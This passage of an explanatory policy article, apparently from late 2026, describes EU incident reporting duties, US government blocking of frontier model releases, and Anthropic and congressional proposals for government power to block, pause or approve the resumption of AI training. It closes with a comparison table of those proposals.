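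The Commission also can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about. The law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is uncertain. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal.

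In the United States, an executive order in June 2026 invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored access to them on July 1, Lawfare reported. ARI found that by August the administration was regularly blocking releases based on unspecified criteria.

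The government has therefore shown that it can stop a developer without a law written for AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that some of the powers the government uses may be legally questionable and that the affected company gets no due process. The known cases also concern releases. An official who can block a release has some influence over whether a company thinks more training is worthwhile, but the company can resume training without that official's permission.

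### Whether Congress would require approval to restart

Developers' proposals for federal law differ on how much power outsiders should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block deployment, while Anthropic's June proposal would let the government block or reverse it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal would also require at least one independent evaluator and impose civil penalties tied to worldwide revenue that increase with repeated violations.

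A later Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The threshold would be more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Under this draft, the government would have had to persuade a judge after the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's next run threatened harm on that scale.

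Amodei's November proposal to let the government block training went further. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger the public even if the others operated safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). According to Parekh, Amodei's fifth principle would block training or deployment at set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. That could become a legal condition for ending a pause, although it is unclear who would decide whether a developer had met it.

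Three major bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The table compares them with Anthropic's proposals.

| Proposal | What outsiders could do | Would a developer need approval to restart training? |
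|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards | Apparently not |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approve advanced models before release | Apparently not; approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Place government evaluators in companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Apparently not, though a limit on growth could delay a restart |
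| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development | The law would forbid some restarts outright |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Ask a court to block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
| Amodei's November principles | Block training, internal use and releases | Not in general, but the government could step in, and a developer below a safety threshold would have to wait |

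Even if officials have the power to block a restart, a developer can resume training while they are deciding whether to object. Congress could close that gap by requiring developers to give notice before resuming paused training and then wait, say, 14 days. If officials raised no objection in that time, training could resume.

None of these proposals will become law quickly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take another 18 months to start. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Unless it gives someone else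 a veto before then, Anthropic alone will decide whether it is ready to resume.
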